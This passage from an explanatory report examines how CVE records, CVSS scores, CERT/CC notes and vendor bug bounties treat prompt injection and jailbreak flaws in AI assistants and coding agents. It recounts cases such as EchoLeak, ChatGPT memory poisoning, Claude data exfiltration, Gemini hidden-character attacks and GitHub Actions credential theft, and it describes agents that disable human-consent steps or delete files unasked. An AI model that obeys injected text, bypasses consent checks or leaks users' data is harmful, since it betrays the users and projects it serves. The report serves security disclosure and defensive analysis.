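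CNAs can make these decisions without a playbook, but they have to rely more on their own judgment. The rules recommend that they consult others about unusual cases. If a consensus forms about a doubtful kind of flaw, the program must consider updating its rules. The survey suggests that no such consensus had formed about prompt injection and other AI flaws by early 2025.

### Reports A to D under the CVE rules

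Suppose the email assistant is a public product and its vendor is a CNA. The results below are inferences from the general rules.

| Report | Eligible for an identifier? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant forward the mailbox | Yes | An attacker gains access to private data |
| B: a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant give a false summary | Doubtful | The security impact is unclear |
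| C: the user obtains forbidden instructions | Normally no | Bypassing an imperfect safeguard doesn't usually count |
| D: the assistant deletes files unasked | Usually no, unless an unsafe default setting caused it | No attacker exploited a weakness |

Report A meets both parts of the definition. The vendor might prefer not to publish it if the assistant runs entirely on the company's servers, where engineers can change the assistant without users doing anything. But the rules recommend disclosing a vulnerability and assigning it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the company has to act. The vendor still decides what counts as significant, though it would be hard to argue that the theft of a user's mailbox doesn't.

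The vendor may find it harder to state the flaw's cause, which a CVE record normally has to include. Version 4.2.0 of the rules lets a CNA temporarily omit the cause if it can't determine it by the time it publishes. If the defense against injection is incomplete and another researcher later steals the mailbox by a different route, the CNA may treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability or keep using the old identifier.

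In report B, the attacker causes the assistant to give a false summary but doesn't read or alter the user's mail. A researcher could argue that the false summary damages the integrity of information the user relies on and violates an implicit policy against strangers controlling the assistant's answers. The vendor could reply that the user can still read the original email and that models produce bad summaries even without an attack. A CNA that can't decide which argument is right should assign an identifier under rule 4.4.3.

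Even then, B might not get its own identifier if the company also received report A. CNAs should assign separate identifiers to vulnerabilities that engineers can fix independently, and a single identifier if they aren't sure whether the fixes are independent. Making the assistant ask before sending mail would stop the theft in A but leave the false summary in B, which suggests two vulnerabilities, but training the model to ignore hidden text would fix both, which suggests one.

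Report C fails under both rule 4.1.6 and the requirement for a security impact unless a specific fault in the safeguard's implementation made the jailbreak possible. The company's ban on certain answers is a policy, but the rules don't define "security policy", and the user gained no access to anyone else's data or account. A researcher could argue that a ban on weapons instructions is a security policy in a broader sense because it protects the public. Most CNAs would probably reject this argument because the program's stated subject is technical cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

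Report D could qualify because of the assistant's settings. The previous rules recommended that CNAs count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. Version 4.2.0 adds that this includes defaults that produce surprising or poorly documented security behavior. If the assistant came with permission to delete files without asking, and its documentation didn't make this clear, a CNA could treat the default as the vulnerability. If the user had turned that permission on, and the company had explained what it did, the CNA should not count it. Anthropic similarly holds users responsible for what follows from Claude Code's auto-accept mode.

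The CNA would still have to consider the deletion a security issue and not just a mistake. The researcher could strengthen the case by showing that a stranger's email could trigger the same deletion through the same default setting. The report would then describe an attack, which the company would have to address even if the original files had never been lost.

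## How have prompt injection flaws been recorded and scored?

CNAs have published at least a few dozen CVE records for attacks that resemble report A. They have also published some for behavior that the general rules seem to exclude. Since November 2024, CNAs have been able to select a cause specific to language models from the CWE catalog.

### A weakness type for prompts

MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the data from the developer's instructions. In one example, an application asks the user for two catalog numbers and inserts them into a prompt. If the user types an instruction after the second number, the model follows it. The programmer can fix this by rejecting any input that isn't a catalog number.

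An email has no fixed format, so the company in report A can't filter its input this way. MITRE also suggests separating outside text from the developer's instructions more clearly, training the model to disregard malicious input, and monitoring its output with separate software. It advises developers to run each test several times, because a model's output varies, and to test again whenever the model changes.

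MITRE uses "prompt injection" to name an attack, which may succeed because of this weakness or another. It therefore warns CNAs to check that the fault lies in how the product built its prompt. The root cause may be different if the product wrongly treated a third party's text as trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection, or if a user jailbroke the model.

The warning matters for Report A because a CNA could defend either of two classifications, and they suggest different fixes. The company may have mixed the stranger's email with its own instructions, which is CWE-1427 and suggests repairing the prompt. It may also have let the assistant act without checking the model's output, which is CWE-1426 and suggests adding a check before the assistant sends mail.

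Some CNAs assign two weakness types to one flaw. In Eclipse Theia, a platform for code editors, opening a stranger's project files could replace the AI's system instructions. The record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a European vulnerability database, lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers functions taken from an untrusted source.

### Six published records

The six records below cover two workplace products, two coding assistants, a chatbot and a package of tools for agents. The scores use CVSS 3.1 unless the table gives another version.

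| Record | Assigned by | Weakness type | CVSS score | Stated impact | What the vendor updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303, GitLab | GitLab | CWE-1427 | 6.4 | An attacker exfiltrates a private issue | GitLab's software |
| CVE-2025-32711 ("EchoLeak"), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | CWE-74, injection | 9.3 | An attacker obtains information over a network | Microsoft's servers |
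| CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | Microsoft | CWE-77, command injection | 7.8 | An attacker runs code on the victim's computer | Visual Studio |
| CVE-2025-54135, Cursor | GitHub | CWE-78, operating system command injection, and CWE-829 | 8.6 | An attacker runs code on the victim's computer without approval | The code editor |
| CVE-2026-4399, Millie chatbot | INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute | CWE-1427 | 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) | A user gets prohibited answers and uses the service for other purposes | The chatbot |
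| CVE-2026-78379, Strands Agents Tools | Amazon | CWE-1427 | 8.1, or 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 | An attacker runs code on the agent's host without human consent | The tools package |

GitLab's record followed the ordinary process most closely. A researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's HackerOne program, and GitLab reserved an identifier in April 2024, before CWE-1427 existed. GitLab published the record in February 2025 and told customers to upgrade, according to *CWE-1427*, a listing kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center. Outsiders need permission to open the record's links to the technical details, so they can't tell from the record whether GitLab changed the model, the prompt or the assistant's access to private issues.

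Cursor's assistant needed approval to edit certain settings files but not to create them. An attacker's text could therefore make it create a file that caused the editor to run the attacker's code. SecurityWeek attributes the flaw to this missing approval, and Cursor's advisory treats the prompt injection as a separate vulnerability that an attacker would have to chain with it. Cursor could therefore fix this flaw without making its model better at resisting an attacker's instructions. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) lists version 1.3.9 as the fix.

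An attacker's prompt could make an agent using Amazon's package turn off the step that asked a human for consent. The package supplies tools for agents and not the model that uses them, so the fix must have been in the surrounding software. Amazon labeled the flaw as a failure to handle prompt input, but it could equally have attributed it to the tool, which let the model control its own consent step. Anthropic treats the comparable bypass in Claude Code as an ordinary vulnerability.

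For GitHub Copilot, Microsoft updated Visual Studio, which again suggests that the flaw was in the software around the model. For EchoLeak, it changed its own servers, but the public record doesn't include details of the change. In the Millie record, the listed cause is the user's evasion of restrictions that came from the model's training, yet the listed fix is a new version of the chatbot. Version 3.6.0 is also listed as both affected and fixed, so a customer can't tell from the record whether it is safe.

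None of the six records confirms a change to a model. This fits NVIDIA's view that CVE identifiers should be assigned to applications, but it's weak evidence that the faults were in the applications. CVE records usually list product versions, so a company that only retrained a model would have little to enter in one.

### Records that the large vendors' rules would exclude

The Millie chatbot is a real case similar to report C. The chatbot gave the user answers it should have refused, and the record identifies no other user whose data leaked. Under the reading of the CVE rules given earlier, this would normally be a bypass of an imperfect safeguard. INCIBE still assigned an identifier and rated the loss of confidentiality as high. The best argument for doing so is that an attacker could also run unrelated tasks at the company's expense, which harms the company even if nobody else loses anything.

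In November 2026, VulnCheck, a security company that assigns many identifiers for other firms' products, published a record for REMS, a monitoring product whose assistant revealed its system prompt to a logged-in user. VulnCheck scored the flaw 4.3 under CVSS 3.1. This record also conflicts with Microsoft's rules, under which extracting a system prompt isn't a vulnerability. Whether such a flaw gets an identifier can therefore depend on which CNA handles it.

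Searches in November 2026 found no prompt injection record that a vendor had formally disputed. In several cases, though, someone other than the vendor assigned the identifier. For example, the security company Tenable assigned one for a flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant that followed instructions hidden in a file name. Tenable named the model in use, SWE-1, in its description but listed only Windsurf as the affected product and gave no fixed version.

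### Working through EchoLeak's score

EchoLeak let an attacker obtain internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim doing anything. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical), while NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, scored it 7.5 (High). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives both sets of ratings. The numbers in parentheses below are the CVSS 3.1 weights for each rating.

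| Component | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can act from | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Action the victim must take | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Whether the harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
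| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

The first four components give the exploitability, on which both organizations agree:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The three losses combine into a single figure. For Microsoft this is:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

Because Microsoft judged that the harm reached beyond Copilot itself, CVSS uses a steeper formula for the impact and raises the total by 8%:

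Impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.7

Score = 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

NIST counted only the loss of confidentiality and treated the harm as confined to one component. This gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. Adding the exploitability value of 3.9 gives a score of 7.5.

Most of the gap comes from how far each organization judged the harm to reach. If NIST had agreed with Microsoft on that alone, its score would have been 8.6. The reach is hard to judge for an assistant built to work across a person's mail and files, because those files could count as part of what Copilot controls or as separate systems that it was only allowed to read. Neither organization explained its choice in the record.

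Vendors sometimes give the lower score. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) shows that GitHub scored the Cursor flaw 8.6, based on high attack complexity and an attacker with some privileges. Under the published formula, those ratings produce 8.5, which is the score in Intruder's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025). Intruder also lists a score of 9.8. The ratings behind that score, which appear in CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), assume low complexity and no privileges.

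Sometimes the vendor provides no score. Salesforce published a record for a code injection flaw in its Anypoint Code Builder, and CISA added a score of 6.5, which is medium severity. CISA rated the losses of confidentiality and integrity as low but, in the same entry, called the technical impact "total", which a customer who looks only at the score would miss.

### Where a probabilistic attack fits badly

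CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. The closest metric in version 3.1 is attack complexity, which has only two values. It is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

A hidden email that steals a mailbox on 20% of attempts could be scored as either high or low complexity. The attacker can't control how the model responds to any one email, which suggests high complexity. But sending enough emails can be counted on to produce some thefts, which suggests low complexity. If Microsoft had chosen high complexity for EchoLeak and changed nothing else, its score would have fallen from 9.3 to 7.5. The reduction is the same whether an attack fails 10% or 99% of the time.

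Two GitLab records show how much this choice matters. In October 2026, GitLab published CVE-2026-96893, a record of a flaw that let one user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly run commands in another user's name. GitLab rated it the same as the 2024 flaw on every component except complexity, which was low instead of high. The new flaw scored 7.3 (High) and the old one 6.4 (Medium). GitLab published no success rate for either, and the difference in complexity may reflect something other than chance. A difference like this also affects the size of a GitLab bounty.

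CVSS 4.0 scores the difficulty of getting past defenses separately from conditions in the target that the attacker doesn't control. The second metric, attack requirements, can cover an attack that needs several tries, but it too has only two values.

Amazon's records show that the extra component doesn't make scoring consistent. Three weeks before the Strands record in the table, Amazon published another flaw that let an attacker bypass human consent, in a different tool from the same package. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists that earlier flaw at 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0. The later flaw has 8.1 and 9.2, so the two versions rank the flaws in opposite order. Part of the reason is that Amazon assumed a user had to take part in the first attack but not in the second. It also recorded a condition in the target for both flaws under version 4.0, but raised the complexity under version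 3.1 for only one.

The impact ratings can vary as much. VulnCheck scored a flaw in LangAlpha, a financial research agent, at 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 because text on a web page could make the agent run code and leak secrets. It scored a flaw in the task manager Vikunja at 2.1, though a project member's text could make a coding agent run commands. An attacker needs write access to the Vikunja project, which justifies some of the gap. But VulnCheck also rated the possible losses as low, and an agent that runs commands on a developer's computer could do serious damage.

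### Why hosted services leave few records

A CVE record is most useful to people who have to install a fix themselves. GitLab customers who run their own copies need to know which versions are vulnerable. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and there is only one current version. Field Effect, a security company, reports that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025 and that customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft published the CVE record in June.

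Microsoft labeled EchoLeak as a flaw in an exclusively hosted service and entered a dash in place of a version number. Many vendors wouldn't publish a record for such a flaw. The vendor decides whether the possible harm is significant enough to warrant one, and by then it has fixed the problem and may expect only bad publicity from announcing it.

The lack of a record can still hurt customers. A company whose employees used Copilot before May 2025 might want to check its logs for signs of data theft, but without a record, it might never learn that there was a period to check. Researchers also lack the records they would need to count such attacks and estimate how common they are.

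Software with version numbers therefore makes up most of the catalog. As of mid-November 2026, the ten newest records in CIRCL's *CWE-1427* listing all specify affected versions. If an assistant like the one in reports A to D ran only on the vendor's servers, it would be much less likely to appear in the catalog than a coding tool with the same weakness.

### How many records are there?

The simplest way to count prompt injection records is to search for CWE-1427. CIRCL's November listing had 29 records, while GCVE's earlier copy, whose newest record dates from August 3, had 19. The total depends on the index as well as the date, since vuln.today's *CWE-1427* had 17 records even though it included one from November.

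The ten additional records at CIRCL all appeared between August 25 and November 11. They may reflect more flaws, more researchers looking for them, or wider use of a fairly new label. VulnCheck assigned four of the ten, so one company's habits can noticeably change the trend.

At least one of the 29 looks like a mistake. Johnson Controls used CWE-1427 for an installer that could load the wrong file, and nothing else in the record suggests that the installer involves a language model.

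The undercount is probably much larger. A search for CWE-1427 misses three of the six records in the table above, including EchoLeak. Microsoft first labeled EchoLeak as command injection and changed the label to the broader CWE-74 in February 2026, according to the change history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Searching descriptions for "prompt injection" would find the Cursor flaw but miss EchoLeak, which Microsoft calls "Ai command injection", and the GitHub Copilot flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) mentions only command injection in its description of the Copilot flaw, whereas Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) explains that prompt injection can trigger it. An accurate count would require reading the records for AI products one by one, and would still omit every hosted flaw that a vendor fixed without publishing anything.

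### CERT/CC's notes on models

CERT/CC's vulnerability notes don't need a CVE identifier, so CERT/CC can use them to describe a weakness that belongs to no particular product. In March 2020, it published a note on neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method. An attacker who can influence the input can change it by an arbitrarily small amount and make the network give a different answer of the attacker's choosing. Examples included a speech recognizer that transcribed the wrong words and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on the road.

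CERT/CC called this a vulnerability in the algorithm. It notified no vendors because the problem was general, and it knew of no specific practical solution. Training on hostile examples makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee safety. The note's CVSS score is 0 because nobody filled in the components, so it doesn't indicate low severity. Three of the note's four writers then worked on *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), a thought experiment about how vulnerability management would have to adapt if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers.

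CERT/CC has since published notes on jailbreaks. One, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), describes how a user could get instructions for making weapons or drugs. When CERT/CC tested the method, ChatGPT removed the user's request as a policy violation, then answered it anyway. OpenAI mitigated the problem, and the note lists no CVE identifier.

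A second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers services from eight companies. Nearly the same text jailbroke all of them, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services. This note has no CVE identifier either. CERT/CC can warn about all eight services in a single note without settling whether the flaw belongs to each product or to something they share.

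DeepSeek, one of the eight companies, told CERT/CC that the apparent leak of its system prompt was a hallucination, and that the report described a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC published this statement and marked DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but the main text still lists DeepSeek among the services that jailbreak affected. Readers can therefore see both positions, which is what some participants in the CVE board's discussion wanted for permanently disputed records.

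CERT/CC's notes look more like ordinary security records when the flaw lies in an agent's tools. *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) concerns a framework for building agents that can run commands on a computer. A document from an untrusted source could make an agent run harmful commands because the framework's filter for them was easy to evade. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2026-2256 and described as command injection. CERT/CC contacted the developer, ModelScope, in January 2026 and published the note in March without receiving a reply or a patch. It advised users to run MS-Agent only where they could trust or check everything the agent would read.

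## What happened to reports that vendors rejected or reclassified?

DeepSeek's objection is public because CERT/CC published it alongside its own findings. Most disputes between researchers and AI companies become public only when the researcher writes a blog post or talks to a journalist, and often the only public record of the company's side is a sentence or two from its message closing the report.

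These accounts are skewed because researchers have more reason to write about a rejection than about a report that went smoothly. The reports published on HackerOne are skewed the other way, since vendors can keep rejected ones private. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who appears in several of the disputes below, has had reports to Anthropic both accepted and rejected. In May 2025, he told the company that text written by a stranger could make Claude Code send data out of a programmer's computer. According to *Claude Code*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Anthropic quickly rated the flaw 7.1 (High) and fixed it in 11 days, and it received a CVE identifier. Five months later, another of his reports to Anthropic about data theft was closed within an hour.

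Nobody publishes an industry-wide count of rejected reports. The closest figure comes from the first year of Google's AI rewards, when about five in six reports led to no product change, though many of those may not have warranted one. Public disputes can show how vendors reasoned and what changed their minds, but not how often they rejected valid reports.

### Two reports labeled as model safety

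ChatGPT's memory feature keeps information from one conversation for use in later ones. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories in a user's account if the user asked ChatGPT to read the page. According to his timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. As in report B, a stranger could influence what ChatGPT told the user, but this time the influence lasted into later conversations. No data had left the account.

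Rehberger sent a second report in June. This time, the planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac application send him everything the user typed and every answer the user received. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to open a link (Schneier, 2024, *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*). OpenAI released a fix in September 2024, and Rehberger published his findings that month without mentioning a payment.

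OpenAI's fix stopped the data theft but did not stop web pages from planting memories, so Rehberger advised users to check their stored memories for false ones. OpenAI treated the theft as a vulnerability and the false memory as something else both times, so it was consistent, though Futurism presents the company as having only partly listened.

The second report also relied on a flaw, unrelated to memory, that Rehberger had reported to OpenAI in April 2023. OpenAI blocked this data exfiltration route in the web version of ChatGPT that December, but then released Mac and Android applications with the same weakness. By June 2024, engineers were looking at a flaw that OpenAI had already accepted and knew how to fix, which may have helped the report as much as the evidence of harm did.

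Other researchers kept finding attacks on ChatGPT's memory feature. In December 2024, the security company Tenable tried to report that comments on popular websites could alter or expose a user's memories through ChatGPT's search tool. It asked OpenAI for a security contact and got an automatic reply pointing to a bug bounty platform. A week later, OpenAI asked for the technical details of its "support ticket", and Tenable had to explain that this was a security report. OpenAI had not released a fix when Tenable published *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. In November 2025, Tenable listed seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including the website-comment attack it had already reported. OpenAI had addressed only some of the seven, according to The Hacker News (2025).

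Rehberger's first report might do better today. It would probably count as context manipulation under Google's current rules, and a researcher could argue that storing a stranger's instructions is a harmful action under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

Anthropic also initially classified a report demonstrating data theft as a model safety issue. On October 25, 2025, Rehberger reported through HackerOne that an attacker's document could make Claude copy a user's past conversation and upload it to the attacker's own Anthropic account, up to 30 megabytes at a time. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as "explicitly out of scope", saying it concerned model safety. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger argues that the attack was a security issue because it involved an adversary, whereas safety concerns accidents. He blamed Claude's default network settings, which let it contact Anthropic's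 servers on behalf of any account.

Anthropic reversed the decision on October 30. It told Rehberger that flaws of this kind were in scope and that a "process hiccup" had caused the closure. He had published his account by then, as SecurityWeek notes. He doesn't mention giving Anthropic new evidence in those five days or receiving a payment.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible because it had accepted his Claude Code report in May without argument, and that report also involved text from a stranger and stolen data. Whoever closed the October report may have applied the exclusion for model content too broadly. Anthropic's documentation could have contributed to the mistake, since it already warned that outsiders could trick Claude into sending them information and advised users to watch Claude and stop it. But Anthropic made the correction after publication, and a researcher with fewer readers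 might have waited longer.

An attack's unreliability can also complicate a report. Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt, then failed for some time until he changed the hidden text. If he had submitted a version that failed, a triage team might have closed the report because it couldn't reproduce the theft.

Rehberger suggested a fix: let Claude contact only the user's own account. The route was still open when another security company, PromptArmor, used it to steal files through Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* describes the flaw as unfixed since Rehberger's report. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data* covers later research in which hidden text in a link made Claude send out earlier conversations through the same route. Anthropic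 had accepted the flaw as a security matter, but for months this did little to protect users.

### Hidden characters in Gemini

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail told Google that Gemini could read characters invisible to people. An attacker could use them to hide instructions in an email or calendar invitation. His account, *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* (published as vict0ni), describes an invitation that looks normal on screen but contains hidden text that Gemini uses when it tells the user about the event.

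Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person into doing something harmful) and that a change would not make users safer, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reported the refusal on October 8, two days after Google opened its dedicated AI bounty. Under either program's rules, a report that Google doesn't consider a security or abuse issue earns nothing.

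Google's decision follows from its impact criterion, since Markopoulos's calendar attack changed only Gemini's output to the user and not the user's account or assets. Android Authority warned in its headline that the flaw could send sensitive information to a stranger. If Markopoulos had demonstrated that, Google would have had to consider a theft instead of a misleading message.

Google's reasoning is weak because this attack is harder to spot than ordinary social engineering, where a careful person can notice an odd sender or a suspicious request in an email. With hidden characters, the email looks harmless and the false information comes from an assistant the user trusts, so it makes little sense to hold the user responsible.

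In FireTail's tests, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the hidden characters, while Grok and DeepSeek did not. Some of Google's competitors had evidently found a defense against this form of the attack, even if they remained open to others, so the usual argument that injection has no complete fix does not settle this case either.

A year earlier, Microsoft had patched a flaw that involved hidden characters. Researchers including Rehberger had combined the characters with prompt injection to steal data from Copilot, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024). Microsoft didn't disclose the details of its fix. The two companies may not have disagreed about hidden characters, since Microsoft's case involved data theft and Google's involved deception.

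### Known issues in Antigravity

Google used a different label for Antigravity, its coding tool with an AI agent, released in November 2025. Within days, researchers reported that a stranger's text could make the agent leak files or run commands. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger described five vulnerabilities. He found that Antigravity still had flaws he had reported in May to Windsurf, the company whose code Google had licensed to build the tool.

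Google's page for bounty hunters listed data exfiltration and code execution as "known issues" that it was working to fix, which made reports of them ineligible for a reward (Willison, 2025). Google also acknowledged the cause there, in a passage that Willison quoted in a discussion reproduced on Brian Lovin's website: the agent was cautious with sensitive files, but "there's no enforcement".

Rules against paying for known issues are normal, and Google had applied one to AI since 2023. They usually protect a company from paying twice for the same discovery. Rehberger observed that Google began publicly listing Antigravity's known issues only after researchers had started to report them. Google may already have known about them privately, but outsiders can't check. If Google learned of a flaw from the first report and then classified all such reports as known, nobody would be paid for finding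 it.

Google's labels also conflicted. Willison quoted a person who had reported a similar flaw as saying that Google "flagged my report as intended behavior", but companies don't usually work on fixes for behavior they intend. Google most likely intended the agent to read files and open web pages but didn't intend strangers to exploit those abilities, so the label describes only the agent's abilities, not their exploitation.

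Users did get a public warning. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a disclaimer about the risks, and Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reports that Google promised to post updates while it released fixes. A disclaimer relies on users to avoid untrusted material, which is hard for programmers whose work involves reading other people's code.

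Two months later, Google accepted a related report. Pillar Security told it on January 6, 2026 that an attacker's text could make Antigravity run code even in Secure Mode, a setting meant to restrict what the agent could do. Google patched the flaw on February 28 and paid a bounty, according to the news site CyberScoop. Pillar had shown that a specific protection failed, but that alone doesn't explain why Google treated its report differently, because PromptArmor had done the same in November. It had shown the agent getting around a default setting that barred it from certain files, and Google classed data exfiltration of that kind as a known issue.

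### Four Copilot reports

In January 2026, the engineer John Russell said that Microsoft had closed four reports he made about its Copilot assistant. The reports included ways to make Copilot reveal its system prompt, get past a restriction on uploaded files, and run commands inside its sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain such code. According to the blog HackingPassion, Microsoft replied that the issues "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne, a security company, says they didn't meet Microsoft's published criteria. Both accounts are secondhand, so some details may be wrong.

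The decisions are easy to predict from Microsoft's rules. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability, and it normally pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker. Running commands in a sandbox doesn't harm others if the sandbox works. Russell would have had a stronger case if he had used those commands to reach another customer's data or Microsoft's own systems.

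One week after Russell's disclosure, according to HackingPassion, Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw that could harm someone other than the attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that a victim who clicked a link could lose personal information, including past conversations, and that the theft continued even after the victim closed Copilot. Microsoft was therefore willing that month to treat manipulation of Copilot as a security problem, provided it had a victim.

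Russell's reports may still have been useful. A system prompt can help an attacker learn which defenses to avoid, and a restriction that fails on uploaded files may later protect something more valuable. Microsoft held only that these weaknesses had not yet harmed anyone, which leaves open whether they could.

### Paid reports without a public warning

Three vendors accepted reports of much the same attack in 2025 and 2026 but did not publish security advisories or assign CVE identifiers. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) describes how he and other researchers tested AI agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that automates tasks in software projects. An outsider could write text in a proposed change or a problem report that made the agent reveal the project's access keys. The victims were the projects' owners. By default, GitHub withholds these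 keys when an outsider proposes a change, but some projects had allowed access.

Guan reported first to Anthropic, in October 2025. He had shown that he could get an agent that reviews code for security flaws to run commands. When Anthropic asked whether he could also steal anything sensitive, he demonstrated that he could. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic then raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100 in November. The score rose only slightly because Anthropic had already rated it Critical.

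The payment looks very small for a Critical flaw. Anthropic may have paid so little because, as it stated, the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It updated its documentation to tell projects to use the agent only on changes they trusted. The bounty policy it published the following May allows it to pay the same amount, $100, for a report that leads it to document a risk users misunderstand. But Anthropic also blocked one of the tools Guan had used, so the problem was not only in the documentation.

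Google paid $1,337 for a report about its Gemini agent. It responded by adding more warnings to the agent's system prompt, but removed none of the tools an attacker could use. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said this left the underlying threat unchanged. He thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would also still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't tried to defeat the fix completely.

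GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first closed the report about its Copilot agent as Informative. It called the flaw a "known issue" with no significant security risk, but also said it had been unable to reproduce it. Guan then examined the product's code and showed that GitHub had built a filter to keep these keys away from the agent, so GitHub could no longer easily describe their exposure as acceptable.

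GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but still called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further. It thanked Guan for starting useful internal discussions, which makes the payment sound more like a gift than a bounty for a vulnerability.

By mid-April, none of the vendors had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* also reported this. None of the vendors answered Lyons's questions. Guan knew of users who had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version and might never learn they needed to change it.

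His objection is strongest for Anthropic's and Google's agents, because projects choose which version of those agents to run, while GitHub's agent runs on GitHub's own servers. The kind of attack can't explain the silence, because GitHub had assigned an identifier to the Cursor flaw, which also let an attacker's text take over a coding agent.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee demonstrated more flaws of this kind, showing that a single problem report from an outsider could compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). The Gemini flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10 (SC Media). That score is hard to reconcile with treating the earlier attacks as limitations that users could manage by reading the documentation.

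### What changed a vendor's decision?

The table compares the disputes by what the researcher had shown when the vendor first decided.

| Case | Harm shown at first | First label | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory, 2024 | False memories in a user's account | Model safety issue | OpenAI fixed the data theft shown in a second report |
| Claude file upload, 2025 | Theft of a user's conversation | Out of scope, model safety issue | In scope after five days |
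| Gemini hidden characters, 2025 | False information shown to a user | Social engineering | Google declined to fix it |
| Antigravity, 2025 | Theft of files and code execution | Known issue or intended behavior | No reward, with fixes in progress |
| Russell's Copilot reports, 2026 | No clear harm to another user | Not a vulnerability | No reported reversal |
| GitHub's Copilot agent, 2026 | Theft of a project's access keys | Informative, known issue | Reopened and paid |

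The ChatGPT case is the only one in which the vendor changed its response after a demonstration of greater harm, and OpenAI accepted a new report but left the original problem unaddressed. In the Claude and GitHub cases, the researcher had demonstrated theft from the start, and the vendor changed its mind after publication or after proof that a protection had failed. Demonstrating harm to someone else seems almost necessary for acceptance, but it isn't always enough.

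Proof that a protection failed may sometimes persuade vendors, whose most common defense is that the behavior is a known limitation of the technology. A company can say this about a model following a stranger's instructions, but less easily about a filter or restricted mode that its own engineers built. In report A, the researcher would therefore do well to check whether the email company had promised any safeguard against unwanted forwarding and, if so, to show that it failed. Unfortunately, researchers have less to prove when a company builds no safeguard.

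A report's classification did not reliably predict whether the vendor would fix the flaw. Anthropic blocked a tool in an agent that it said wasn't built to withstand prompt injection, and Google worked on Antigravity flaws that it refused to pay for. But after Anthropic accepted Rehberger's report, attackers could still use the same route to send data out of Claude. Most completed fixes were narrow. They blocked one way of sending data out or removed one tool, but the model still followed injected instructions.

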